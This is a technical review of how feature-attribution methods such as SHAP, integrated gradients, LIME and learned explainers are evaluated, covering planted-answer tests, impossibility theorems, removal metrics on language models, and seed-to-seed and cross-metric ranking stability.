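Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, used three synthetic tasks in which the important features were known in advance. Each task had 5,000 examples, 20 features and three classes. A formula gave each class a score from a few of the features, and the label was the class with the highest score after random noise was added. In the linear task, five features determined the scores. The sparse nonlinear task used formulas such as $\sin(x_0)+x_1^2$, and the interaction task used formulas such as $x_0x_1+x_2$.

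All methods explained the same trained network for each task. Katakam repeated the experiment with four random seeds, each with new data and a new network. The method under test, AGOP-IxG, is Katakam's own. It filters the gradient $g$ through a matrix before multiplying it by the difference between the input and the average input:

$$e_j=(x_j-x'_j)\,(gM_K)_j, \qquad M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

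Here $g_i$ is the gradient on training example $i$, and $M_K$ keeps only the main directions of $M$. This strengthens patterns that are common in the training gradients and removes rare ones. "SHAP" in this study means DeepSHAP with 200 background examples. Integrated gradients used 50 steps, with the average input as its reference. The table shows the average rank correlation with the planted answer and the time taken to explain 1,000 test examples.

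| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.02–0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 33 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 2 |
| Input times gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 14–15 |

SHAP beat integrated gradients on all three tasks but took about 16 times as long. Katakam's interest in AGOP-IxG is a reason for caution about that method's lead, but it matters less when comparing these two established methods. It matters more that SHAP averaged over 200 references while integrated gradients used one, because averaging may have smoothed out irregularities in the network. Running expected gradients with the same 200 examples would show how much of SHAP's advantage comes from the references.

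The correlations look low partly because the planted answer contains many ties. In the linear task, the 15 irrelevant features all have a true score of zero. With the usual treatment of ties, a method that orders the five relevant features perfectly but gives the others small, unequal scores can reach a correlation of only 0.76. In the sparse task, each class score depends on only two or three features, which lowers this limit to between 0.52 and 0.62. SHAP and AGOP-IxG therefore scored close to the realistic maximum there.

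The network may also have used the irrelevant features. On the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam reports 84% to 85% accuracy on the test data and 100% on the training data, even though the labels contained random noise. To fit that noise, the network had to learn details that the scoring formulas can't explain, and the irrelevant features probably helped it do so. Scores on those features could then accurately reflect how the network works. In the sparse task, AGOP-IxG gave them 24% of its total attribution, compared with 41% for SHAP, but some of this difference may come from filtering out the network's real use of those features.

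Katakam excluded misclassified examples because the network might have used different features for them. The same could be true of correctly classified ones.

### When the planted answer is itself a convention

For the nonlinear tasks, Katakam calculated the correct answer by multiplying each input by the derivative of the true score. This differs from what SHAP and integrated gradients compute. Consider the function

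$$s=x_1^2+x_2$$

at $(1,1)$ with a reference of zeros. The derivatives are 2 and 1, so multiplying them by the inputs gives 2 and 1. After normalisation, the "correct" answer is $(2/3,\ 1/3)$. But each term adds exactly 1 to the output, and there is no interaction. Exact Shapley values and integrated gradients both give $(1,1)$, or $(1/2,\ 1/2)$ after normalisation. Both would lose marks for a correct calculation.

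The order can also change. At $(1,\ 1.5)$, input times gradient gives 2 and 1.5, which puts $x_1$ first, although $x_2$ contributes more (1.5 against 1). The sparse task contains squared terms like $x_1^2$, so its ranking of methods depends partly on how closely each method resembles input times gradient. The linear task avoids this problem because input times gradient equals the exact contribution in a linear function.

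Another difficulty is that the labels in all three tasks depend only on which class has the highest score, so adding $x_0$ to every score would leave the labels unchanged. A network trained on the labels could therefore compute a class's logit from features missing from that class's formula and still classify everything correctly.

Katakam also ran ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, on the Adult Income and Credit Card Default datasets. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of features removed, from 0 to 50%, and lower is better.

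| Method | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Input times gradient | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

The five methods nearly tie, and whether integrated gradients or SHAP scores higher depends on the dataset. Katakam concludes that all five identify comparably important features. But the comparison does not include a random ranking, so the near-tie may instead mean that accuracy depends little on which features one removes. Accuracy is also a weak measure of lost information on the credit data, because about 78% of the customers did not default and always predicting "no default" would do slightly better than the original network's 77.4%.

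### Additive explanations of additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that are sums of separate terms, so the exact value of each term is known. Each term may involve several features. If a term involves two, they add the explanation's scores for both features and compare the total with the term's value, which avoids having to choose how to divide the interaction between them.

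This is useful for the credit model, where Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the 12 joint points from missed payments and debt differently. With either method, the two scores add up to 12 and tenure gets the same score, so both methods would get full marks.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested KernelSHAP, LIME and three other methods on 2,000 synthetic formulas and on models trained on four real datasets. They measured error as the cosine distance from the correct answer, which is 0 when the proportions are identical. KernelSHAP was the most accurate. On the three tabular datasets, its average error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On a network for small images of digits, KernelSHAP's error rose to 0.049.

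On the synthetic formulas, every method became less accurate as the formulas gained more features, more interactions and more features in each interaction. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that all the methods eventually fail. KernelSHAP's failures probably come more from estimation error than from the definition of Shapley values. If groups of features don't share any terms, exact Shapley values with the marginal value function add up to the correct total for each group. More samples should therefore reduce most of KernelSHAP's error.

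One of the other methods, SHAPR, estimates Shapley values that account for correlations between features. It did worse than KernelSHAP, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. The result is less surprising because the test derives the correct answer from the model's formula, and therefore counts any credit a feature gets through correlation as an error.

### What an attribution can't guarantee

The planted-answer tests mostly check whether a method assigns the right scores. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined whether a user can infer from a correct score how the model's output would change if the input changed slightly. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan might want to know whether a higher income would help.

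Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. This form of linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as do Shapley values with a single reference or the marginal value function.

The theorem also assumes that some of the reference inputs lie outside the small range of values the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units are usually flexible enough.

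An example with one feature shows how the proof works. Let the input be 1 and the reference 0, and suppose the user wants to know how the output changes as $x$ varies between 0.8 and 1.2. Model A is $f(x)=x$. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at the reference to 1.2 at $x=0.8$, then falls with slope $-1$. Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in each. But increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

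The score can also change while the local behaviour stays the same. If model B started at −4 instead of 0, the feature's score would be 5, although the model's behaviour between 0.8 and 1.2 would be the same. By linearity, the argument also applies to models with many features, because one can put the example in one feature's function and keep the others constant.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of a test that uses the score to decide between two possible local behaviours. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For any such test,

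$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no test based only on the score can guarantee better results than guessing. The plain gradient does better on one narrow task, because it always shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined average performance. They considered models of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. They state that if the average of $X^n$ over the reference inputs lies between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope at $x=1$ have different signs in more than a quarter of cases. The claim seems to need a further condition, such as references that average zero. With $n=2$ and a single reference at 0.8, the stated condition holds, but the signs differ in only about 2% of cases.

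They then ran experiments on eight tabular and image datasets, training ten networks on each and explaining 20 test examples per network. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They tested whether each method's attributions could predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and whether they could identify the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on both tasks. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all five methods were close to chance.

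Bilodeau and colleagues made the first task harder than necessary by predicting an increase whenever the score was above a threshold. As with job tenure in the credit model, a score's sign depends on whether the feature's value is above or below its reference. If half of the inputs lie below the reference, predictions based on the sign are right only half the time, even for $f(x)=2x$. Dividing the score by the difference between the input and the reference gives the correct slope of 2. The experiments show that reading the scores directly is unreliable, but a better rule might have given somewhat more accurate predictions for the trained networks.

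The theorem shows that, in general, a positive score doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the feature doesn't matter nearby. The scores may still be correct as a division of the difference from the reference, and they may be informative for a restricted type of model, such as a linear one, or for a particular trained network. The theorem applies to both SHAP and integrated gradients, so it gives no reason to prefer either. To find the effect of a higher income, a user can raise the income and run the model again, the kind of direct approach that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

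### Learned explainers are missing from these tests

None of these five studies tested a learned explainer. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Jethani and colleagues compared learned feature selectors with one another on synthetic data with 11 features. The known important features determined the labels, so the experiment could not show whether the selections matched a model's computation.

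The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to any learned explainer that reproduces the scores of a method with both properties. It therefore applies to a perfectly trained FastSHAP with a single reference. FastSHAP's default conditional value function can break the linearity condition when features are correlated, because one feature may get credit for another's term. The theorem then doesn't apply directly, but that isn't evidence that the scores predict the effect of a change any better.

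A hand-set model would let a researcher separate the sources of a learned explainer's error. The interaction test by Lee and colleagues has ten features, so a researcher could compute exact Shapley values from all 1,024 subsets, then train FastSHAP on the same network, with zeros for the missing features. Any difference between FastSHAP's scores and the exact values would be error from learning. Any difference between the exact values and the planted answer would come from how the two are defined.

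The colour-counting network would need more care. With FastSHAP's default surrogate, visible orange pixels would reveal where an orange patch was, and each hidden pixel in that patch would have a 50% chance of being orange. The visible pixels would then get some credit for the hidden ones, so a perfect explainer would not match the planted answer. Filling hidden pixels with the grey background would avoid this, because each pixel could then get credit only for its own colour and its part in the final comparison of counts.

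## Comparisons on language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as an embedding. This changes what counts as a feature, how to remove it and which output a method can explain. A fair comparison must also make these choices the same way for every method.

### Tokens, embeddings and longer answers

KernelSHAP switches whole tokens or words on and off, while integrated gradients needs its scores added up over each token's embedding. For token $j$ with embedding $e_j$ and reference embedding $e'_j$, the score is

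$$\text{IG}_j=\sum_k (e_{jk}-e'_{jk})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(e'+\alpha(e-e')\big)}{\partial e_{jk}}\,d\alpha$$

Removing a word can mean deleting it, replacing it with a placeholder or setting its embedding to zero. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" produces a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. A placeholder keeps the other words in position, but it may never have appeared in the model's training data. Deletion has no equivalent in integrated gradients, which needs a reference embedding at every position. For a matched comparison, KernelSHAP should therefore replace each absent token with the reference embedding that integrated gradients uses.

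Many prompts also contain instructions, such as a request to answer with one word. Removing the instructions can change the output more than removing the evidence does, so it is best to keep them fixed and score only the text being studied.

If the model answers with one word, every method can explain that word's logit. Longer answers are harder to explain because each generated token depends on the ones before it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes the usual approach, which attributes each generated token separately, discards the scores on earlier generated tokens and adds up the scores on the prompt.

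Suppose a prompt says that Anna buys 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2, and the model writes "12" and then "10". An attribution for "10" might give 0.6 to the generated "12" and 0.4 to the "2" in the prompt. The usual approach discards the 0.6, so the explanation of "10" omits the "3" and the "4". Walker and Ewetz pass the 0.6 back to the tokens that produced "12". If "3" and "4" contributed equally to "12", each gets 0.3, and "2" keeps its 0.4.

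They report that faithfulness improved by an average of up to 40% on multi-step reasoning tasks. However, their method replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The credit applicant's integrated-gradients scores of 8, 4 and −6 would become 0.67, 0.33 and 0. A comparison of SHAP and integrated gradients after this step can't test whether either method gets the signs right.

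### Soft removal and its bias

Removal tests on text usually remove whole tokens in order of their scores. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a softer version that scales the scores to between 0 and 1 and uses them as probabilities. Soft-NS (normalised soft sufficiency) keeps each token with a probability equal to its scaled score and sets the embeddings of the others to zero. Soft-NC (normalised soft comprehensiveness) instead removes each token with that probability.

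Both measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token move from their original values. Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ and $D_{\text{remove}}$ be these distances for the two procedures, and $D_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\ D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Higher is better for both. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this favours methods with high average scores. Consider two attributions for an invented four-word review:

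| Word | Attribution A | Attribution B | B after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| thoroughly | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| film | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| a | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Attribution B's scores are three times attribution A's, so both rank the words identically. On average, Soft-NS keeps 20% of the input for A and 60% for B, so the model's output usually stays closer to the original for B. Soft-NC removes those same shares, so the output usually changes more for B. B therefore tends to score better on both tests, even though it contains no better information about the model.

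Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. For $\pi=0.2$, A needs no change ($\alpha=1$), while B needs a power of about 8. Both then keep 20% of the words in expectation. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 target shares from 5% to 95%, with 15 random draws at each, and report the area under the resulting curve.

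After the correction, A and B keep the same amount of text, but B keeps "dull" 72% of the time and A keeps it 32% of the time, so B would score better if that word alone determined the output. The result still depends on how a study scales the raw scores to between 0 and 1. Here, dividing each method's scores by its largest score beforehand would make A and B identical. Methods that produce negative scores, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, also need a common rule for handling those scores.

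### How the correction changed the rankings

Huang and Chan tested the methods on two language models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They published uncorrected scores only for Llama on film reviews, so scores from before and after the correction can be compared only in that setting. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with the model's attention weights. Value zeroing measures the effect of setting one token's internal representation to zero.

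| Method | Words kept | Soft-NS before | Soft-NS after | Soft-NC before | Soft-NC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 | 0.013 | 0.437 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 | 0.005 | 0.412 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 | 0.005 | 0.410 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 | 0.006 | 0.404 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 | 0.006 | 0.399 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 | 0.006 | 0.402 |
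| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 | 0.004 | 0.433 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.420 |

Before the correction, random scores ranked second on Soft-NS, and the ranking mostly followed the number of words kept, with a rank correlation of 0.83. After the correction, random scores ranked last, attention rose from seventh to first, and value zeroing rose from last to second. Integrated gradients fell from third to fourth but stayed ahead of the other purely gradient-based methods.

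Random scores beat all four purely gradient-based methods on corrected Soft-NC. Averaged over five datasets, integrated gradients beat random scores on Soft-NS for both models (0.504 against 0.427 for Llama, 0.458 against 0.365 for Mistral). On Soft-NC, it beat random scores for Llama (0.864 against 0.779) and tied with them for Mistral (both 0.499). It did slightly worse than random scores on Soft-NC for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Huang and Chan also note that most methods beat random scores only when the target share is above about half.

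The test didn't include a SHAP method, so the effect of the correction on SHAP's rank is unknown. The closest method it included was DeepLIFT, which DeepSHAP builds on. DeepLIFT did slightly better than integrated gradients on all four averages for the smaller models, by 0.001 to 0.023. Integrated gradients used only 16 steps, below the usual minimum of 20, so integration error may have contributed to this gap.

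Grad-ELLM had the best average Soft-NC for both models, but it had an advantage in tuning. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan used these same scores to choose how many network layers it should combine, while most competitors ran at default settings. Its lead on Llama also depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, where the scores are between 1.6 and 2.4. Values above 1 mean that removing some of the words changed the output more than zeroing all of them. Without BoolQ, value zeroing leads with an average of 0.57 and Grad-ELLM drops to fourth with 0.55.

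A transformer normally redirects its attention when words are removed. Huang and Chan repeated the test with attention frozen at its original values, so that it measured only the effect of losing the words' content. For Mistral, integrated gradients and random scores again nearly tied on Soft-NC, at 0.601 and 0.602, so the change in attention doesn't explain integrated gradients' poor result.

### SHAP and integrated gradients on internal features

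Methods can score features other than tokens, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use it because its features often correspond to recognisable concepts, whereas a single unit of the original model can respond to several unrelated ones.

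Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP and integrated gradients to such features. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for its seventh layer. They trained two classifiers, called probes, on sentences from film reviews to predict sentiment from the features active at the last token. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. The main test covered 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of the validation sentences.

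All methods explained each probe's logit rather than its probability. For the linear probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient times the difference from the reference should then give identical scores, as they do for any logistic regression with a shared reference. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that the scores agreed to within $10^{-6}$, which rules out many mismatches in settings.

For the neural-network probe, SHAP means DeepSHAP with 100 background examples. Integrated gradients explained the same output but used the average of those examples as its single reference, so the two methods' references matched only partly. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.62. Some of the disagreement could come from DeepSHAP averaging over many references while integrated gradients used one.

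Xie and Al-Moubayed tested the scores by steering the language model. They increased one feature's activation at the last token, converted the features back into the model's own activity and ran the model from there. They then measured how much this changed the difference between two logits, "wonderful" minus "awful". They used the model's output after an unedited pass through the autoencoder as the baseline, so the autoencoder's own errors did not count as effects. The table shows rank correlations between the attributions, averaged over 2,000 sentences, and the measured effects. "Importance" ignores signs, while "direction" includes them.

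| Probe and score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network, gradient times difference | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Linear, all three methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear, raw weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP and integrated gradients predict a feature's importance almost equally well, and neither reliably predicts the direction of its effect. With 116 features, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.28 runs from about 0.10 to 0.44, so the study was too small to detect a moderate difference between them. When the researchers steered the feature at every token instead of only the last one, the importance correlations fell to 0.210 for SHAP and 0.152 for integrated gradients, and neither remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

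Averaging probably explains much of the failure on direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its average in the test sentences and its average in the background. Both groups are random samples of the same reviews, so this difference is mostly due to chance. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and an average of 0.50 in the test sentences scores −0.04 if its background average is 0.52 and +0.04 if it is 0.48, even though raising the feature raises the probe's output in both cases. The raw weights don't depend on this difference, and they predicted direction fairly well (correlation 0.41).

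Scores for individual sentences avoid the cancellation. In a further test on 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set one active feature at a time to zero. The correlation between the sentence-level SHAP scores and the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. These correlations were weak, but better than those of the averaged scores, which were clearly negative.

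The results were also weak because the methods explained the probe, while steering tested the language model. A feature can help a probe recognise sentiment even if GPT-2 makes little use of it when predicting "wonderful" or "awful". An attribution could therefore be faithful to the probe and still fail this test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know whether attributions find the features that matter to the language model. For comparing attribution methods, though, it would be more informative to measure the effect of steering on the probe's output as well.

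Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways that should change the sentiment, and checked whether the scores identified the features whose activation had changed. SHAP achieved an AUROC of 0.79 when they added a clause such as "it was" followed by a sentiment word, but only 0.52, close to chance, when they deleted a sentiment word. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Position may matter too, because the added clause comes at the end of the sentence, where they read the features, while a deleted word can be anywhere. Integrated gradients equals SHAP for the linear probe used here, so this experiment can't separate the two methods.

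### Deletion, placeholders and log-odds

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) examined word-level explanations of decision models, which are language models adapted to return probabilities for a fixed set of options in a single pass, without writing an answer. For example, a decision model might read a patient's notes and return probabilities for "immediate", "urgent" and "non-urgent".

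The main experiment used 100 inputs and one model with 0.8 billion parameters. It covered synthetic notes like these and sentence pairs where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Delaunay compared KernelSHAP, using up to 512 word subsets per input, against LIME and against removing one word at a time. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted option's probability when the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words are removed.

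| Task | KernelSHAP, deletion | Random, deletion | KernelSHAP, placeholder | Random, placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three options | 0.658 | 0.195 | 0.584 | 0.297 |
| Sentence pairs, yes/no | 0.563 | 0.156 | 0.466 | 0.234 |
| Patient notes, three options | 0.453 | 0.056 | 0.426 | 0.111 |
| Patient notes, yes/no | 0.422 | 0.052 | 0.341 | 0.086 |

When placeholders replaced words, KernelSHAP's scores fell on every task, while those of a random ranking rose. The placeholder itself probably disturbs the model, whichever word it replaces. On the three-option sentence pairs, KernelSHAP's advantage over random shrank from 0.46 to 0.29. More than half of that change came from the rise in the random ranking's scores, which a study reporting only KernelSHAP's scores would miss. Scoring subword tokens instead of whole words changed these measures by at most 0.03.

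Delaunay also compared KernelSHAP on probabilities with KernelSHAP on log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The choice matters most when the model is very confident. If removing a word lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943, so the word looks unimportant on the probability scale even though the log-odds fell by over a third.

On the 100 inputs, the log-odds version had higher comprehensiveness on two of the four tasks and lower on the other two, whether Delaunay measured the fall in probabilities or in log-odds. In a pooled test of this model and three others, which had 24 inputs each, the log-odds version did significantly better when the fall was measured in log-odds, its own scale, but there was no significant difference when it was measured in probabilities.

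Sampling error also makes small differences hard to interpret. On ten inputs, KernelSHAP's rankings from 512 subsets had a correlation with those from 1,024 of only 0.84 for the three-option questions and 0.81 for the yes/no questions. The estimates had not converged, so a gap such as 0.658 against 0.664 between the two versions could disappear with more subsets.

Larger differences appeared when Delaunay added rules to the instructions. For example, the model had to classify a routine note as "immediate" if it contained either of two code words. Removing one code word has almost no effect while the other remains. Across 28 cases in which the models followed such a rule, both versions of KernelSHAP always ranked the two code words highest. Removing one word at a time achieved a precision of 0.71, and LIME achieved 0.89. With three interchangeable code words, KernelSHAP was again perfect,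 while removing one word at a time fell to 0.64 and LIME to 0.57.

A single score per word can't show whether the rule needs both words or only one of them. Delaunay therefore estimated Shapley interactions, which measure how much two words together add beyond their separate effects. The interaction is negative if either word is enough and positive if the rule needs both. With three interchangeable words, the interactions recovered the rule in 89% of cases on log-odds and 57% on probabilities. For rules that required two words together, the figures were 92% on log-odds and 100% on probabilities, so the better scale depends on how the model combines its evidence.

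The audit didn't include integrated gradients. Delaunay points out that commercial decision services usually return only probabilities, so users can't compute gradients. But all the models in the audit have open weights, so a follow-up could add integrated gradients and use the placeholder's embedding as the reference for both that method and KernelSHAP.

### Learned explainers for text

None of these studies of language models tested a learned explainer. Jethani and colleagues' experiment on hospital discharge notes included all three families, but their scores were nearly tied. Yang and colleagues trained an explainer to predict Shapley values for text classifiers, but its scores varied between training runs. This leaves little evidence on how learned explainers compare with SHAP and integrated gradients on current language models.

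FastSHAP is hard to apply to language models partly because it scores every feature for every class. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a prompt of 200 tokens, that would be 20 million scores for each generated token. An explainer could instead cover only a few label words, or take the token to be explained as an extra input. Decision models avoid the problem because they have few outputs, so a 200-word note with three options needs only 600 scores.

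The compute needed to train a learned explainer is another obstacle, but it matters less if KernelSHAP is slow. Delaunay reports that a KernelSHAP explanation with 512 subsets takes 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the faster models. That seems optimistic, because at the fastest model's reported peak of 40 requests per second, an explanation would take at least seven seconds, even after skipping repeated subsets. A slower KernelSHAP would make a learned explainer more attractive to a service that explains every decision, provided the instructions and options stay the same. If they change often, the explainer would have to take them as inputs and learn from many examples of each kind.

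The planted rules would suit a first test because the code words are interchangeable, so exact Shapley values should divide the credit between them almost equally. If a learned explainer consistently favoured one of the words, that would be an error from its training, and the researcher could measure it without running KernelSHAP to convergence on every text.

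## Whether rankings hold across seeds, metrics and human users

A study's ranking of explanation methods may depend on chance, the choice of metric or the people who use the explanations. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds shows how much the ranking varies by chance. Large benchmarks show how much it depends on the metric, and user studies test whether explanations that score better help people make decisions.

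### Five sources of chance

A comparison of SHAP, integrated gradients and learned explainers can give a different result when repeated, for five reasons:

- Model training starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order. Two runs can produce equally accurate models that rely on different features.
- Training a learned explainer involves the same kind of randomness.
- KernelSHAP draws random feature subsets, and expected gradients draws random points on its paths.
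- Methods that use many references usually draw them at random from the data.
- The test inputs are a sample of all the inputs the model could receive.

Not every method is subject to all five sources of variation. Integrated gradients with a single reference and a fixed number of steps always gives the same scores for the same model and input, so its results vary only with the model and the test inputs.

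A nested design covers all five sources. The researcher trains several models with different seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). For each model, they train several explainers and run the sampling methods several times with new subsets and backgrounds. Every method explains the same test inputs, and methods that need a background sample share each draw. The researcher then averages each method's results within a model and subtracts one method's average from the other's, giving one difference per model.

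Here are invented scores for two methods on five models:

| Model | Method A | Method B | Gain of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.72 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.66 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |

The gains have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The 95% interval for the mean gain is

$$0.02 \pm 2.78\times\frac{0.03}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.02 \pm 0.037$$

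The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five numbers give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The interval runs from −0.017 to 0.057, so the winner is undecided. With three models, the same standard deviation would give an interval of ±0.075. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the researcher would need 12 models to exclude zero.

Pairing makes the interval narrower. Both methods score poorly on model 4 and well on model 2, and subtracting one method's score from the other's on each model removes this shared variation. Treating the ten scores as unrelated would give an interval of about ±0.08.

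### Why thousands of test images can't replace several models

With $M$ models, $E$ explainers per model and $n$ test inputs shared by all of them, the variance of the average gain is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{explainer}}}{ME}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{input}}}{n}$$

Adding test images reduces only the last term. Suppose the gain varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 10,000 images, the interval for a single model is about ±0.006. A team that tested only model 1 would report a gain of 0.05 ± 0.006 for method A, while a team that tested only model 2 would report a loss of 0.01 ± 0.006. Both results would be statistically significant, but the teams would name different winners.

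The narrow interval is still right for some users, such as a bank that wants to explain one particular credit model and doesn't need to know how the methods perform on others. But a paper that recommends a method for general use needs results from several models.

The formula also shows that a team that can train 15 explainers gets a more precise answer by training one on each of 15 models than three on each of five, provided it can also train the ten extra models. At the speed of FastSHAP's Imagenette experiment, training 15 explainers would take about 37 hours.

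Published comparisons of these methods often use a single trained model. Jethani and colleagues fine-tuned one classifier for each image dataset, so their narrow intervals can't account for variation between classifiers. Katakam trained a new network for each of four seeds, which is better, but an interval from four models still extends about 1.6 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

### LATEC: 17 methods and 20 measures

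Running more seeds doesn't help if the result depends on the measure. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) examines this dependence with LATEC, a benchmark of 17 explanation methods and 20 measures. Eleven of the measures assess faithfulness, six assess robustness (whether explanations stay similar after small changes to the input) and three assess complexity (whether an explanation concentrates on a few features).

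Klein and colleagues used three datasets and three network designs for each of three kinds of data: ordinary images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which represent an object's surface as a set of points. Some methods work only on certain networks or data, which left 7,560 combinations of method, measure, dataset and model. They scored 50 inputs for each combination, for a total of 378,000 scores.

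The faithfulness measures often disagreed. On images, integrated gradients ranked first on deletion but twelfth on ROAD, although both tests remove the highest-scored pixels. Occlusion, which covers one area of an image at a time, ranked third on a test that alters whole regions and sixteenth on one that changes pixels in small steps. Klein and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to such similarities between a method and a measure. A study that uses only one or two measures can therefore favour a method by accident. AttributionLab's removal tests were also a weak guide, as they predicted its planted answers poorly.

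Klein and colleagues quantified the disagreement by calculating how much each method's rank varied from one measure to another. For faithfulness on a ResNet-50, to which 14 of the methods apply, the average standard deviation was 3.35 places, compared with about 4 for completely random ranks. They also tested whether each method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks, at the 10% level, on each of nine combinations of image dataset and model. For faithfulness, the ranks of expected gradients varied significantly less in all nine combinations, those of KernelSHAP in seven, DeepSHAP in six and integrated gradients in three.

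Their proposed ranking scheme keeps the measures separate for as long as possible:

1. Rescale the scores and take the median over the 50 inputs for each combination.
2. Average these medians over the datasets and models for one kind of data.
3. Rank the methods on each measure.
4. Report the mean and median of each method's ranks, along with their standard deviation.

The standard deviation shows whether an average rank of 8 comes from consistently middling results or from a mix of very good and very bad ones. The table gives mean ranks for the methods most relevant here, out of 17 methods for images and scans and 14 for point clouds. Lower ranks are better.

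| Method | Faithfulness: images | Scans | Point clouds | Robustness: images | Scans | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 5.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 4.8 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 9.0 |

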